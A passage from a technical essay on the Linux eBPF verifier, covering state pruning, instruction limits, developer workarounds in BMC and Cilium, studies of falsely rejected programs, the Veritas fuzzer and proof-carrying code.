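These figures assume that the verifier walks every path to its end. State pruning usually spares it most of that work. Tardy and Chaignon (2025), in *Making Sense of State Pruning*, explain it with a program of six instructions in which instruction 2 may jump over instruction 3:

1. Before simulating anything, the verifier follows the program's jumps and marks the instructions where it will later compare states. These include branches, the places they jump to, and the instructions after calls.
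2. It simulates instructions 1 to 6, saving its state at 2 and at 4. At instruction 2 it also puts the other side of the branch on a stack of work to do.
3. At the exit it takes that work from the stack and arrives at instruction 4 again, this time without having passed through 3.
4. It compares the new state with the one it saved at 4. If the saved state covers the new one, it stops.

The verifier has then analysed six instructions instead of nine. A saved state covers a new one when $\gamma(\text{new}) \subseteq \gamma(\text{saved})$, so if every value allowed by the saved state was safe from here on, every value allowed by the new one is too. For example, a saved range of [0, 10] covers a register that now holds 0. A saved state in which r0 was still unwritten covers any value of r0, since the verifier has already shown that the rest of the program is safe without a value in r0.

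Full states rarely fit this well, so the verifier tries to compare only the parts that matter. It ignores the values of numbers not marked as precise, and since Linux 4.14 it has also ignored registers that the rest of the program never reads. Tardy and Chaignon show a program that reads through r6, which points to one of two stack addresses depending on the path. The verifier has to walk both paths and counts 13 instructions. If the program overwrites r6 just before the read, the verifier no longer needs to compare the old addresses, and the count falls to 12 although the program is one instruction longer.

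In the series of tests above, `index` behaves like the count of negative elements in the earlier loop. The verifier gets through 18 tests in a few hundred instructions if the program only stores `index` for a user to read, but if the program uses it to pick an entry from a table, no two states match and the verifier hits the limit.

A programmer can get around this by keeping the total in a global variable, whose value the verifier does not track, and masking it to 18 bits before the read. The verifier then has one state, "some number below 262,144", instead of 262,144 states, but the program does extra work at run time.

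Saving and comparing states also takes time, so the verifier doesn't do it everywhere. Since 5.3 it has normally saved a new state only after passing at least two jumps and eight instructions since the last one. Rules like this are guesses about typical programs. According to Tardy and Chaignon, pruning and the analyses behind it make up around 15% of the verifier, and developers have tuned its heuristics by trial and error for a decade.

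Kernel developers are still revising the matching rules. A patch set by Puranjay Mohan relaxes one of them, and for a test program that dequeues packets, this cuts the number of instructions analyzed from 1,686 to 1,385. But if a rule is too loose, the verifier can mistake reachable code for dead code and remove it.

### The limits, and how they reached one million

The first eBPF verifier, in Linux 3.18, limited a program to 4,096 instructions and would analyse at most 32,768 before rejecting it. qmonnet (2021), in *Did you know? eBPF program size limit*, traces the analysis limit through 64,000 in Linux 4.7, 96,000 in 4.12 and 128,000 in 4.14. Linux 5.2 raised it to one million in 2019 and dropped the separate cap on program size for privileged users.

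Starovoitov gave his reasons in the patch. Earlier work had made the verifier much faster, so a million instructions now took about a tenth of a second on an ordinary x86 machine. Before that, a specially crafted program could take several seconds to verify. The 4,096 figure also misled people, because a program of a few hundred instructions could fail on the other limit. Sometimes adding a debugging print made a program load, and removing code made it fail. One likely reason is that a print calls a helper function, and the verifier compares states after such calls, which gave it another chance to prune.

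Developers had already found ways around the old limits. Some wrote loaders that compiled the program with a constant such as `MAX_FOO` set to 100, tried to load it, and if that failed, lowered the constant and tried again. Others split one program into many, joined by tail calls, which jump from one eBPF program to another that the verifier has checked separately. The most advanced users attached lists of programs, with no limit on their length, to the kernel's traffic-control hook.

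The main limits today are:

| Limit | Value | When a program reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a program | 1,000,000 for privileged users, 4,096 for others | Rejection |
| Instructions analysed | 1,000,000 | Rejection |
| Branches waiting for analysis | 8,192 | Rejection |
| Saved states per instruction | 64, for unprivileged users only | More analysis |
| Nested function calls | 8 levels, counting the main program | Rejection |
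| Stack | 512 bytes | Rejection |
| Consecutive tail calls | 33 | The next tail call does nothing |

Users with neither full administrator rights nor, since Linux 5.8, the `CAP_BPF` permission are still limited to 4,096 instructions per program, if the system lets them load programs at all.

The figures for waiting branches and saved states come from a June 2025 copy of the Linux kernel verifier source. The limit on waiting branches can reject a program that would otherwise take little work to analyse. The verifier follows one path to its exit before it returns to any branch it has put aside, so a straight run of 8,193 undecided tests overflows the stack of waiting branches before pruning can help. The limit used to be 1,024, but Starovoitov raised it because it was rejecting valid programs.

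Once the verifier has saved 64 states for an instruction, it stops saving new ones there but does not reject the program. This leaves fewer states to prune against later, so the verifier may analyse more instructions. Starovoitov added this limit to guard against malicious programs, which the verifier then rejected in 0.4 seconds instead of 6.5.

Starovoitov wrote in the kernel's documentation in 2019 that the only way to know whether a program will fit within the limit is to try to load it. He also promised that later kernels would accept every program that earlier ones had accepted.

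### BMC: two programs become seven

Memcached is an in-memory key-value store that websites use to reduce the load on their databases. The kernel's networking code can take up more than half of its processor time. *BMC* (Ghigoff, Sopena and colleagues, 2021) puts a small cache written in eBPF in front of Memcached to answer requests before that code runs.

BMC handles requests that read a value over UDP. If it has the value cached, it swaps the addresses in the incoming packet, writes the value in and sends the packet back. If not, the packet goes on to Memcached, and BMC copies the outgoing reply into its cache. When a client writes a value, BMC marks its copy as invalid.

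Jia, Qin and colleagues point out in *Rex* that this design needs only two programs, one for incoming packets and one for outgoing packets. Ghigoff and colleagues had to write seven, connected by tail calls. For incoming packets, one program filters the packets and four others hash the keys, prepare the reply, write the reply and invalidate old entries. For outgoing packets, one program filters and another updates the cache.

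The work that overruns the limit is simple. BMC has to go through keys and values byte by byte, to hash them or to copy them, and the verifier follows such loops pass by pass. BMC ran on Linux 5.3, the first version with bounded loops, and the later constructs that let the verifier leave a loop early did not exist. Chaignon (2021), in *BMC*, a summary of the work, compares two of the seven programs:

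| Program | Instructions | Instructions analysed |
|---|---|---|
| `prepare_packet` | 178 | 181 |
| `hash_keys` | 142 | about 788,000 |

The verifier processes more than 4,000 times as many instructions for the shorter program, and `hash_keys` alone uses nearly four-fifths of the limit. Another program with a comparable count would not fit under the same limit. The verifier checks each tail-called program separately, so seven programs each get their own limit of one million instructions.

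Splitting the program was not enough, so Ghigoff and colleagues also capped keys at 250 bytes and values at 1,000, limits they found by trial and error. The key cap excludes no traffic, since Memcached itself accepts no longer keys. The value cap excludes some real traffic, though about 95% of the values in a study of Facebook's workload were smaller. BMC passes larger values to Memcached, so requests over the cap are only slower. The code that looks for write requests also limits how far into the packet it searches. The program already checks every byte against the end of the packet, which is all that safety requires, so this limit is there only to reduce the number of jumps the verifier has to follow.

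BMC still answered up to 18 times as many requests as unmodified Memcached, and up to 6 times as many as a version patched to spread its traffic over several sockets. Even when BMC could handle only a quarter of the requests, throughput tripled.

Splitting BMC into programs linked by tail calls adds code and takes time on every packet. A tail call does not return and carries no arguments, so each program has to save its progress in a map for the next one to read. The fixed maximum value size also wastes memory, since every cache entry reserves room for the largest value that BMC accepts, even if it holds a 32-byte value.

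### Cilium: testing against many kernels

Ghigoff and colleagues needed their programs to pass the verifier on one kernel, but Cilium's developers don't choose which kernel a customer runs. A program that stays under the limit on one version may exceed it on another.

Chaignon (2025), in *test verifier changes on cilium bpf programs*, writes that Cilium's programs are probably the largest open-source eBPF programs. Users switch features on and off when they build and load them, so the same source yields many programs, and only a few combinations come near the limit. Cilium therefore has a test suite that loads its programs in configurations chosen to be as hard on the verifier as possible, with different sets of configurations for older kernels. For each program, the suite records how many instructions the verifier analysed, how many states it held and how long it took. In one sample result,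 for the program that handles packets leaving a container, the verifier analysed 748 instructions, far below the limit, in 306 microseconds. A script plots results for the same program on two kernels side by side.

When a program gets too close to the limit, the remedies are much the same as in BMC. Developers can split it with tail calls, use bounded loops, or rearrange the code so that it has fewer branches or so that pruning works better. qmonnet says Cilium regularly adjusts its code in this way. Bugs in particular kernels can also cause rejections. In one case that Jia and colleagues found, the verifier rejected a correct memory access because of a known bug. Not every kernel had the fix, so Cilium's developers rewrote the access so that the program would load on all of them.

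Developers backport verifier changes to long-term kernels, so a kernel's version number does not determine which verifier it has. Chaignon's timeline of pruning marks more than a dozen such changes. An update to an old kernel can therefore change how much of the limit a program uses.

The instruction count also depends on the compiler. Derri, Lawall and Lazri (2025), in *Performance evaluation of the Linux kernel eBPF verifier*, compiled a program with two string-comparison loops using three versions of Clang. The verifier completed more passes with Clang 8 than with Clang 14 or 18 before it rejected the program. For three passes or more, the newer compilers produced 56 to 60 instructions, compared with 55 for Clang 8.

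Kernel developers use Cilium as a test case. Chaignon lists four commits for which developers measured the effect on Cilium, and three of those commits changed how the verifier tracks or compares values for pruning. This gives Cilium some protection, but nobody checks a smaller project's programs before a heuristic changes.

Derri and colleagues looked for such breakage. They loaded 144 published programs, the largest with about 3,600 instructions, on eight kernels from 4.19 to 6.10. Once they had fixed problems such as missing helper functions and kernel settings, every tested kernel from 5.0 on accepted all 144, and 4.19 rejected one for exceeding its limit. Starovoitov's promise held for programs of this size. The sample is weak evidence about the programs that cause developers the most trouble, because developers publish a program after making whatever splits and caps it needed to pass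 a verifier.

LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reported on a 2025 proposal by a developer named Xu that would remove the variation by turning the verifier into a separate module. One version could then serve several kernels, and compilers might eventually run the verifier themselves.

### Functions that the verifier checks once

Starovoitov has said that one million felt like a big number in 2019. He blames most overruns on forced inlining and unrolling, which he regards as habits from the years when eBPF had neither functions nor loops. Until Linux 4.16, programmers had to mark every function `always_inline`, which made the compiler copy the function's body into each place it was called. LWN reported that he told a conference in 2024 that many users still do this because old examples keep circulating. In his slides, bpfconf's *modernize bpf*, he wrote that the mark is no longer necessary.

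The kernel now accepts two kinds of function, static and global. The verifier analyzes a static function again at every call, using all the information it has about the arguments at that point. It analyzes a global function, available since Linux 5.6 (2020), only once, separately from its callers, and at each call checks only that the arguments have the right types.

Suppose a function loops over 100 elements with 120 instructions per pass, and a program calls it 100 times in a row:

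| Form of the function | Instructions in the bytecode | Instructions analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Inlined | about 12,000 | 1,200,000, rejected |
| Static | a few hundred | 1,200,000, rejected |
| Global | a few hundred | about 12,500 |

The static version makes the program smaller but does not reduce the verifier's analysis. The 100 calls lie on one path, so when the verifier reaches the second call, it has not finished checking the path from the first and cannot use it to prune the second.

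Making a function global can reduce the verifier's work by a factor larger than the number of calls. In a test that Starovoitov posted to a Linux kernel mailing list, the verifier analysed 46,378 instructions with one function inlined five times in a profiler for Python programs, and 6,102 with the same function made global, about 7.6 times fewer. Presumably each inlined copy ended in several different states, and the verifier had to check the code that followed from each of them. The verifier treats the return value of a global function as any possible number, so it continues with one state after the call.

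The price is whatever the verifier knew about the arguments. Here is a function that reads from a table of 100 entries:

```
int weight(u32 i)
{
    return table[i];
}
```

The program calls `weight` 100 times, passing the constants 0 to 99 as `i`. If `weight` is inlined or static, the program passes, because the verifier has the exact value of `i` at every call. If `weight` is global, the program fails, because the verifier assumes `i` could be any 32-bit number. The programmer has to add `if (i >= 100) return 0;`, whose condition is never true when the program runs. The verifier also doesn't carry the range of a global function's return value back to the caller. If `weight` only returns 0 to 3 and the caller uses the result as an index into four elements, the caller must check or mask it first. A pointer argument needs a null check inside the function, unless the programmer declares that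 it is never null.

In a June 2026 demonstration, *BPF verifier complexity limit*, viveksb007 (2026) called a function containing a 300-pass loop from a 280-pass loop. With the function inlined, the program had 38 instructions, and the verifier gave up after processing 1,000,001. With a separate static function, the program loaded after 6,742. viveksb007 attributes this to the outer counter not being part of the function's starting state, which lets the verifier reuse its first analysis. But the verifier does not prune against a state it has yet to follow to the exit. A likelier reason is that the function only reads memory and gets the same argument every time, so the compiler can move the call out of the outer loop, which would leave the verifier only one call to analyse. The demonstration therefore may not show that a static function is enough on its own.

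Starovoitov's advice works for programs that repeat the same code. It would have done little for BMC, where the verifier's work came from a single loop over the bytes of a request. Programs like BMC needed the iterators and run-time cut-offs of later kernels.

### PREVAIL: merging paths where they meet

PREVAIL, a 2019 research verifier that runs outside the kernel, is used by Microsoft's eBPF for Windows in place of the Linux verifier. It avoids path explosion by merging the states of paths that reach the same instruction into one state that covers them all, then continuing from that state. In the series of tests at the start of this section, `index` lies in [0, 1] after the first test, [0, 3] after the second and [0, 262,143] after the eighteenth. PREVAIL analyses each of the 55 instructions about once and accepts a read from a table of 262,144 entries.

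Merging blurs facts that hold on one path only, so PREVAIL refuses some programs that the Linux verifier accepts. In this one, `a` has 64 elements, and a position of 100 stands for "nothing found":

```
found = 0; pos = 100;
if (a[3] == key) { found = 1; pos = 3; }
if (found)
    x = a[pos];
```

The Linux verifier analyses two paths separately. On one, `found` is 1 and `pos` is 3, so the read is in bounds. On the other, `found` is 0 and `pos` is 100, but the program never reaches the read. A merged state has `found` in [0, 1] and `pos` in [3, 100] but doesn't record that `pos` is 100 only when `found` is 0, so the read looks unsafe.

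PREVAIL makes up for some of this by recording relations between pairs of values, of the form $X - Y \le c$. Analysts call a set of such relations a zone. Suppose a program checks once that a packet holds at least `len` bytes, then reads byte `i` for every `i` below `len`. From $i - len \le -1$ and $len - size \le 0$ it follows that $i - size \le -1$, so every read lies inside the packet. The Linux verifier can't make this step because it keeps a separate range for each register, so BMC's loops check every byte's position against the packet's end. Zones describe only differences, so they cannot express that two numbers always add up to 800, which the program with two stack traces in one buffer depends on.

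Derri and colleagues ran the Linux verifier and PREVAIL on the same 144 programs. The Linux verifier accepted 143 of them in kernel 4.19 and all 144 in kernel 6.10. PREVAIL accepted 143 in its 2019 version but only 140 in its latest one. They suspect a regression but have not explained the drop. The 2019 version of PREVAIL accepted the program that Linux 4.19 rejected as too complex. The Linux verifier took less than a second per program, while PREVAIL's time grew with program length, reaching several seconds.

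The ranking reversed on the string-comparison loops. PREVAIL's latest version accepted the program at every tested size, up to 200 passes, and was faster. Linux 6.10 still rejected some of those sizes. PREVAIL widens its ranges until another pass adds nothing new, so its work does not depend on the number of passes.

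## Three collections of rejected programs

Derri and colleagues loaded 144 published programs with almost no rejections because the developers had already got them through a verifier. The versions that failed rarely become public. Researchers have collected rejected programs from three sources: commits in which developers worked around a rejection, questions and bug reports from developers who were stuck, and builds of existing programs with unusual compiler settings.

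### Workarounds in Cilium, Aya and Katran

Jia and colleagues searched the commit logs of three projects by keyword and then read the matches. Besides Cilium, they used Aya, a library for writing eBPF programs in Rust, and Katran, Facebook's load balancer. They found 72 commits that respond to a refusal by the verifier, and they report that the original program was safe in all 72. They sorted the commits by what the developers did:

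| Workaround | Cases |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeded a limit | 27 |
| Steering the compiler towards bytecode that the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changing the code to help the verifier | 15 |
| Avoiding a verifier bug | 9 |
| Reimplementing an existing function | 1 |

The total is 74 because they added one issue each from BMC and from Electrode, a research system that speeds up distributed protocols.

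The 27 splits and simplifications have the same cause as BMC's seven programs. The 15 changes to help the verifier are more varied. For example, Cilium's code for checking network policy may find the rule it needs through either of two pointers. The developers had copied one pointer into the other and used a `goto` so that both cases ran the same lines. The verifier then recorded the pointer as a plain number and refused the program. The developers fixed this by moving the check into an inlined function and calling it from both places, which gives each path its own copy of the code.

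In another Cilium program, the verifier mistook a 32-bit number on the stack for a 64-bit pointer and refused the load because its size was wrong. The developers fixed this by reading the number from the structure it had come from. This refusal also looks like a verifier bug, so the rows are not sharply separated. The only reimplementation is in Aya, whose developers wrote their own versions of `memset` and `memcpy`, the standard routines for filling and copying memory, because the verifier refused the ones that came with the compiler.

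In the 22 cases of steering the compiler, an optimisation that is correct for C broke a rule of the verifier. One program loaded a 32-bit field and used only its upper 16 bits. LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, shortened this to a 16-bit load, which the verifier refused because it was the wrong size for the field. The developers marked the load `volatile`, which forces the compiler to perform it as written. However, Jia and colleagues note that many programs pass only when compiled at the optimisation setting `-O2`.

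### A 32-bit copy of a packet pointer

Another of the 22 cases concerns the `data` field of the structure that describes a packet to an eBPF program. The kernel's header files declare the field as a 32-bit integer, but it stands for the 64-bit address of the packet's first byte. When a program loads the field, the verifier therefore treats the loaded value as a packet pointer, and the kernel replaces the load with one that fetches the full address.

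Cilium's C code read the field and later used it to read a byte of the packet. Without the instructions in between, Clang's output was:

```
1  r9 = 32-bit load of the field data
2  w6 = w9
3  r2 = the byte at r6 + 22
```

The registers w6 and w9 are the lower halves of r6 and r9, and writing to w6 sets the upper half of r6 to zero. After line 1 the verifier records r9 as a packet pointer. Line 2 copies only the lower half of that pointer, so the verifier records r6 as a plain number and rejects the attempt to read memory through it at line 3.

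Clang emitted line 2 because, under the rules of C, a 32-bit load leaves the upper half of the register empty, so copying the lower half copies the whole value. The Cilium developers avoided the 32-bit copy by writing the load in inline assembly, with a 64-bit pointer variable as its result. LLVM does not optimise inline assembly and can no longer assume that the upper half is empty, so it copies all 64 bits.

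Jia and colleagues count this as an incorrect refusal of a safe program, which is true of the C source but not of the bytecode. If the kernel had run the bytecode, line 2 would have discarded half of a kernel address, and line 3 would have read from the address formed by the remaining half. The verifier checks only the bytecode, so its refusal was correct. Some of the 72 cases are therefore false rejections only if "the program" means the developer's source code.

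### Rejections reproduced on one kernel

*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, by Yusheng Zheng and colleagues, starts from 936 reports of rejected programs, drawn from Stack Overflow questions, GitHub issues, commits that fix a rejection, and the kernel's test suite. Zheng and colleagues tried to rebuild each program with Clang 18 and load it into Linux 6.15.11. They kept the 235 programs that the verifier rejected and dropped the other 701 because the verifier no longer rejected the program, the program needed a special environment, or the source was missing.

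Each of the 235 cases includes the failing source and the developer's own fix, and Zheng and colleagues classify it by where the fix went:

| Where the fix went | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program's source | 191 | 81% |
| The compiler | 18 | 8% |
| The environment | 14 | 6% |
| The verifier | 12 | 5% |

They call the 191 cases program bugs and the other 44 rejections of correct source. They sort the bugs into 12 root causes, 10 of them specific to eBPF. The most common are:

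- a number without a limit, used as an offset or length (24 cases);
- a corrupted or outdated dynptr, an object through which programs access memory whose size is known only at run time (23);
- a packet access without a bounds check on every path (22);
- a missing null check (19).

Where a fix was made is a poor guide to whether the original program was safe. The verifier rejects the safe loop over 128 elements because its state repeats, but accepts it once a developer adds a second counter. That changes the source, so under this rule the original loop would count as a program bug. Most of Jia and colleagues' 27 splits and 15 helpful changes would count as bugs too. Conversely, a misconfigured environment can make a correct program fail even when the verifier's analysis is precise. The number of false rejections among the 235 could therefore be higher or lower than 44.

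The sources also affect the proportions. The kernel's test suite contains many unsafe programs that its developers wrote to check that the verifier rejects them. The test suite probably accounts for many of the 23 dynptr cases, and for the 11 in which a program restored interrupt settings in the wrong order, since few developers use either feature.

None of the 12 root causes covers programs that exceed the verifier's limits, although such programs make up the largest group in Jia and colleagues' table. One likely reason is that Zheng and colleagues kept only programs that a 2025 kernel still refuses. A program that failed in 2018 because it had more than 4,096 instructions would usually load on that kernel.

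The verifier's error messages do not distinguish false rejections from real bugs either. Zheng and colleagues replaced register names and offsets in the messages with placeholders, which reduced 167 distinct messages to 82. The most common, "invalid mem access 'scalar'", is the final error in 28 of the rejections, which have nine different root causes. The verifier reports it when a program tries to read memory using a plain number instead of a pointer. The 32-bit copy in Cilium produced an older wording of the same message.

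In one of the 28 cases, the program cast an offset to a pointer without adding it to the start of the packet, which is a real mistake. In another, the program chose between an IPv4 and an IPv6 header, checked that the packet was long enough, and read a port number. Its source was correct, but Clang merged the two branches so that the verifier saw a plain number on one path. The fix changed how Clang compiled the code but kept the program's logic.

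### The same sources under other compiler settings

*bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Hao Sun, 2025) uses 1,588 refused object files to test a method for giving the verifier proofs. Sun compiled existing eBPF programs, including those of Calico, a networking system for clusters, with different versions of Clang and different optimisation settings, and collected the object files that the verifier refused. Because the sources come from working projects, he treats a refused build as a safe program that the verifier wrongly rejected.

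Starovoitov asked why Sun's paper mentioned only 512 programs. Sun replied that many of the files came from the same source, and that he had counted two files as duplicates when the verifier analysed the same number of instructions and states for both. Any two of the 512 therefore differ in at least one of those counts, but many may fail for the same reason. Starovoitov had tried to sort the failures himself and found many of them similar. Sun had noticed this too and attributed it to compiling the same source repeatedly. He had given up on a full classification because there were too many kinds of message, and instead posted a rough list of 13, including out-of-bounds packet accesses and programs that were too large.

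One of his examples uses a map with 501 bytes in each entry, so valid positions run from 0 to 500. The map's name suggests that it records system calls. Clang 19 at optimisation level `-O1` produced code that does the following:

| Step | What the verifier records | What can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Load a 64-bit number into r8 | r8 is any number | any number |
| 2. Copy r8 to r1 and clear the upper half of r1 | r1 is any 32-bit number | r1 equals the lower half of r8 |
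| 3. Leave if r1 is greater than 499 | r1 in [0, 499], r8 still any number | lower half of r8 in [0, 499] |
| 4. Keep only the lowest nine bits of r8 | r8 in [0, 511] | r8 in [0, 499] |
| 5. Write one byte at position r8 of the entry | position up to 511, refused | position at most 499, safe |

Step 4 gives the same number as r1. Once step 3 has passed, the number is at most 499 and fits in nine bits, so the lower half of r8 has nothing above its ninth bit and step 4 removes only the upper half. When a program simply copies a register, the verifier marks the original and the copy as equal, and a later test on one narrows the range of both. But Clang clears the upper half of r1 by shifting the register left by 32 bits and back again, and the first shift ends that link, so the test in step 3 narrows only r1.

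The verifier refuses the program because of positions 501 to 511, none of which can occur. The program would load if it used r1 as the position, or if each entry had 512 bytes, which would leave 11 bytes per entry unused. Sun thinks small improvements to the verifier would not solve cases like this.

In another example, from Calico, the program sets a pointer to 0 unless a number is 6, and later reads through the pointer only if the same number is 6. The verifier tracks the number as a range, [0, 255], which cannot exclude a single value in the middle. It therefore cannot record that the number is not 6 on the path where the pointer is 0, and it goes on to analyse an impossible case in which the pointer is 0 and the number is 6. It could keep this fact by splitting its state into the numbers below 6 and those above, but Sun points out that such extra states would give it more to explore.

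Sun analysed his examples by hand and asked readers to report mistakes, and one analysis does seem to be wrong. The program takes a number from 0 to 255, subtracts 4, jumps away if the result is below 2, and then checks whether the original number is 0. Sun reasons that if the program doesn't jump, the number must be at least 6, so the code for 0 can never run. But the comparison is unsigned, so it treats 0 minus 4 as 4,294,967,292. The program jumps only for 4 and 5, so 0 reaches the check. The program may still be safe because of code elsewhere, but the lines Sun quotes don't show that.

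Sun infers the safety of most programs in the collection from their origin. With proofs, the verifier accepts 403 of the 512, which is strong evidence that those are safe. The evidence for the other 109 is that their source belongs to a working project. But a compiler can turn correct source into bytecode that the verifier ought to refuse, as the 32-bit copy in Cilium shows.

### Why the collections give no rate of false rejection

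The false rejection rate is the share of safe programs developers try to load that the verifier refuses. All three collections contain only refused programs, so they don't show how many safe programs developers tried to load. If developers had tried 1,000 safe versions during the years that Jia and colleagues searched, the 72 commits, counted as one refusal each, would give a rate of 7.2%. With 100,000 versions, the rate would be 0.07%. Commits also undercount refusals, since a developer may try ten versions before committing the one that works.

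In Zheng and colleagues' sample, 19% of refusals were of programs whose source code was correct. This is not the share of correct programs that the verifier refuses. If the verifier refused one correct program in a million, and developers made very few real mistakes, the figure could still be 19%.

The collections cannot settle which causes of refusal are the most common either, because each method of collecting favours some causes over others. The share of cases that come from the compiler illustrates this:

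| Collection | Cases from the compiler |
|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 22 of 74 (30%) |
| Zheng and colleagues, all rejections | 18 of 235 (8%) |
| Zheng and colleagues, correct source only | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Sun | all 512, because he varied only the compiler settings |

Published programs have the opposite bias because they already include the changes needed to pass the verifier. The 144 programs that Derri and colleagues loaded would give a rejection rate close to zero, but a sample like theirs can include BMC only as the seven programs that pass, not as the two that its design needed. Similarly, the Cilium program with the 32-bit copy is in Cilium's repository with its assembly workaround, so it loads.

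Some programs leave no record because developers expected the verifier to refuse them and never wrote them. APNIC's *Demystifying performance of eBPF network applications* (2026) explains that developers can write simple network functions entirely in eBPF, but that this is much less feasible for general networked applications, partly because of the verifier's limits on complexity and loops. Another reason is that an eBPF program cannot wait for a file or for a message from another service.

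The choice of projects narrows the sample further. In the 2023 keynote *A tale of two eBPFs*, Benson argued that popular uses with stable code bases bias our views of eBPF, and listed Cilium and Katran among the well-known projects. Both are among the three projects that Jia and colleagues studied, so two of the three have developers who know the verifier unusually well. These developers may run into rejections more often because their programs are large, but they may also avoid many that would stop a beginner.

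To measure the rate, someone would have to record every program version that a group of developers tried to load, then decide independently of the verifier which refused versions were safe. Researchers have built a tool that can make that decision, but they use it on random programs.

### Veritas, a fuzzer with its own definition of safety

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it many generated inputs. Earlier fuzzers for the verifier ran the programs it accepted and watched for problems such as illegal memory accesses. This method could find unsafe programs that the verifier had accepted but not safe programs that it had refused, because refused programs never run.

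Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues (2025), in *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, compare the verifier with a second checker. Their fuzzer, Veritas, works as follows:

1. It generates a short random program, usually of 5 to 30 instructions, and gives it to the verifier.
2. A component named SpecCheck translates the program, instruction by instruction, into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. For each instruction, about 2,000 lines of specification define its effect and the conditions that make it safe.
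3. The prover checks whether these conditions hold for all inputs. It works with exact formulas for the values, so a fact such as "r1 equals the lower half of r8" isn't lost.
4. If the prover and the verifier disagree, Veritas reports a bug.

SpecCheck takes about 10 seconds per program on average, and it gave up on 0.2% of the programs. This is far too slow for the kernel, but it is fast enough for testing. In three months of intermittent running, Veritas found 15 bugs and raised no false alarms. In three of them the verifier accepted unsafe programs, and in nine it refused safe ones. Another let programs use atomic instructions on private memory, where they serve no purpose, and the remaining two were faults in the verifier's own execution. The nine false rejections divide by cause as follows:

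| Cause | Bugs | Fixed when the paper appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse records of values or memory | 4 | 0 |
| Mistakes in the verifier's code | 4 | 3 |
| Rules that differ between similar instructions | 1 | 0 |

Developers had also fixed all three bugs that let unsafe programs through. Lyu and colleagues write that the kernel's maintainers usually prioritize security problems over usability problems, and that some of the outstanding fixes would need new algorithms or substantial restructuring.

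One of the four bugs with coarse records affects code like this, where `array` has 11 elements:

```
if (x < 11) {
    res = compute_value();
    array[x] = res;
}
```

The variable `x` lies on the stack, at an address divisible by four but not by eight. The program loads `x` into a register to test it, and the verifier narrows the register's range to [0, 10]. The verifier does not apply this range to the copy on the stack when its address is not divisible by eight. The call to `compute_value` then overwrites the register, so the program loads `x` from the stack again, and the verifier has no limit for it. The verifier refuses the write to `array[x]`, although it is safe, because of where the compiler placed `x`.

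Mistakes in the verifier's code can affect even simpler programs. One program sets two neighbouring elements of an array of 32-bit values to 1 and 2. The elements share an eight-byte stack slot. When the program writes the second, the verifier treats the slot as holding a pointer, without checking its recorded type, and rejects the write as an attempt to corrupt that pointer. This happens only to programs without permission to read kernel addresses.

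The verifier allows the bitwise AND of a pointer and a number as an atomic instruction but refuses it as an ordinary one, although both carry the same risk of revealing an address.

These results do not give a rate of false rejection either. Developers do not write programs like the random ones that Veritas generates, and Lyu and colleagues count the causes of false rejections rather than the rejections themselves. Their study also leaves out the largest group in Jia and colleagues' table, because the specification defines a program as safe only if it executes at most a million instructions, and the generated programs are much too short to reach the verifier's limit on analysis. The specification covers all 171 instruction codes in the eBPF standard that are still in use, but only 50 of the kernel's 455 helper and kernel functions. Veritas does show that the verifier refuses some safe programs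 of two instructions, which neither Rice's theorem nor the work of following many paths can explain.

### What the refusals cost developers

None of this measures how much time developers lose. Deokar, Men and colleagues came closest in *An Empirical Study on the Challenges of eBPF Application Development* (2024). They collected 743 Stack Overflow questions about eBPF and trained a classifier to sort them by hook, programming language, development stage and topic. One topic was error handling and verifier messages, alongside maps, tools, performance and kernel integration.

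About 44% of the questions were about the two most popular kinds of hook, XDP for incoming packets and kprobes for tracing kernel functions. Questions about other hooks took much longer to resolve. A handful of users answered most of the questions. Many of the difficulties with tools arose because the documentation no longer matched the code, and these were easy to resolve once someone pointed out the mismatch.

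Deokar and colleagues measured how long questions stayed open, not how long developers worked on the problems. A question can wait a week for one of the few people who can answer it while the developer does something else. A developer who spends a day rewriting a program without asking anyone never appears in the data. The study therefore doesn't measure how many hours developers lose to verifier refusals, let alone to false ones.

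Lyu and colleagues give an anecdote about a developer working on sched_ext, the part of Linux that lets people write CPU schedulers in eBPF, who spent hours debugging the false rejection of the access to `array[x]`.

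## The eBPF Certificate Framework and proofs supplied with the program

When the verifier refuses a safe program, the developer usually rewrites the program. Another option is to leave the program alone and give the kernel a proof that it is safe. George Necula and Peter Lee proposed this in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) and called it proof-carrying code. It works as follows:

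1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, which states what must hold before each kind of instruction may run. For example, a read needs an address inside a permitted region.
2. The author of a program writes a proof that the program meets the policy and sends it with the code.
3. The kernel goes through the code and builds a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that every instruction meets its condition.
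4. The kernel checks that the proof establishes this formula, then runs the code without further checks.

The kernel doesn't have to trust the author, because it builds the formula itself. If someone tampers with the code, the formula changes, and the old proof is valid only if the new code is safe for the same reasons. Necula and Lee tried this on network packet filters written in assembly language. Each program's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Producing the proofs was the main difficulty.

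In *A proof-carrying approach to building correct and flexible BPF verifiers*, Nelson, Wang and Torlak (2021) applied the idea to eBPF. Their main concern was unsoundness, since the verifier is complex and some of its bugs could let malicious programs through. In their design, developers improve the analysis in user space, which sends proofs to a fixed checker in the kernel.

Hao Sun and Zhendong Su's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only when the verifier cannot proceed on its own. Sun presented the idea in 2024 and posted the first of four planned patch sets, with 17 kernel patches, in November 2025.

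### From a blocked check to an accepted proof

The example in Sun's cover letter for the patches is a short program with a branch that no run can take. In words rather than bytecode, it is:

```
1  w1 = a random 32-bit number
2  shift w1 right by 31 bits, filling with copies of the sign bit
3  w1 = w1 & -134
4  if w1 > -1, go to 7
5  if w1 != -136, go to 7
6  r1 = r2
7  return 0
```

Line 6 reads r2, which the program has never written, so it breaks a rule. But the shift copies the sign bit into all 32 positions, which leaves 0 or −1. The mask turns this into 0 or −134. Line 4 jumps away if the value is 0, so only −134 reaches line 5, and the program jumps there too. The verifier's records are too coarse to show this:

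| Point in the program | What w1 can be | What the verifier records for w1 |
|---|---|---|
| after line 2 | 0 or −1 | signed range [−1, 0], all bits unknown |
| after line 3 | 0 or −134 | three bits zero, the other 29 unknown |
| after line 4, no jump | −134 | any negative number up to −134 with those three bits zero |
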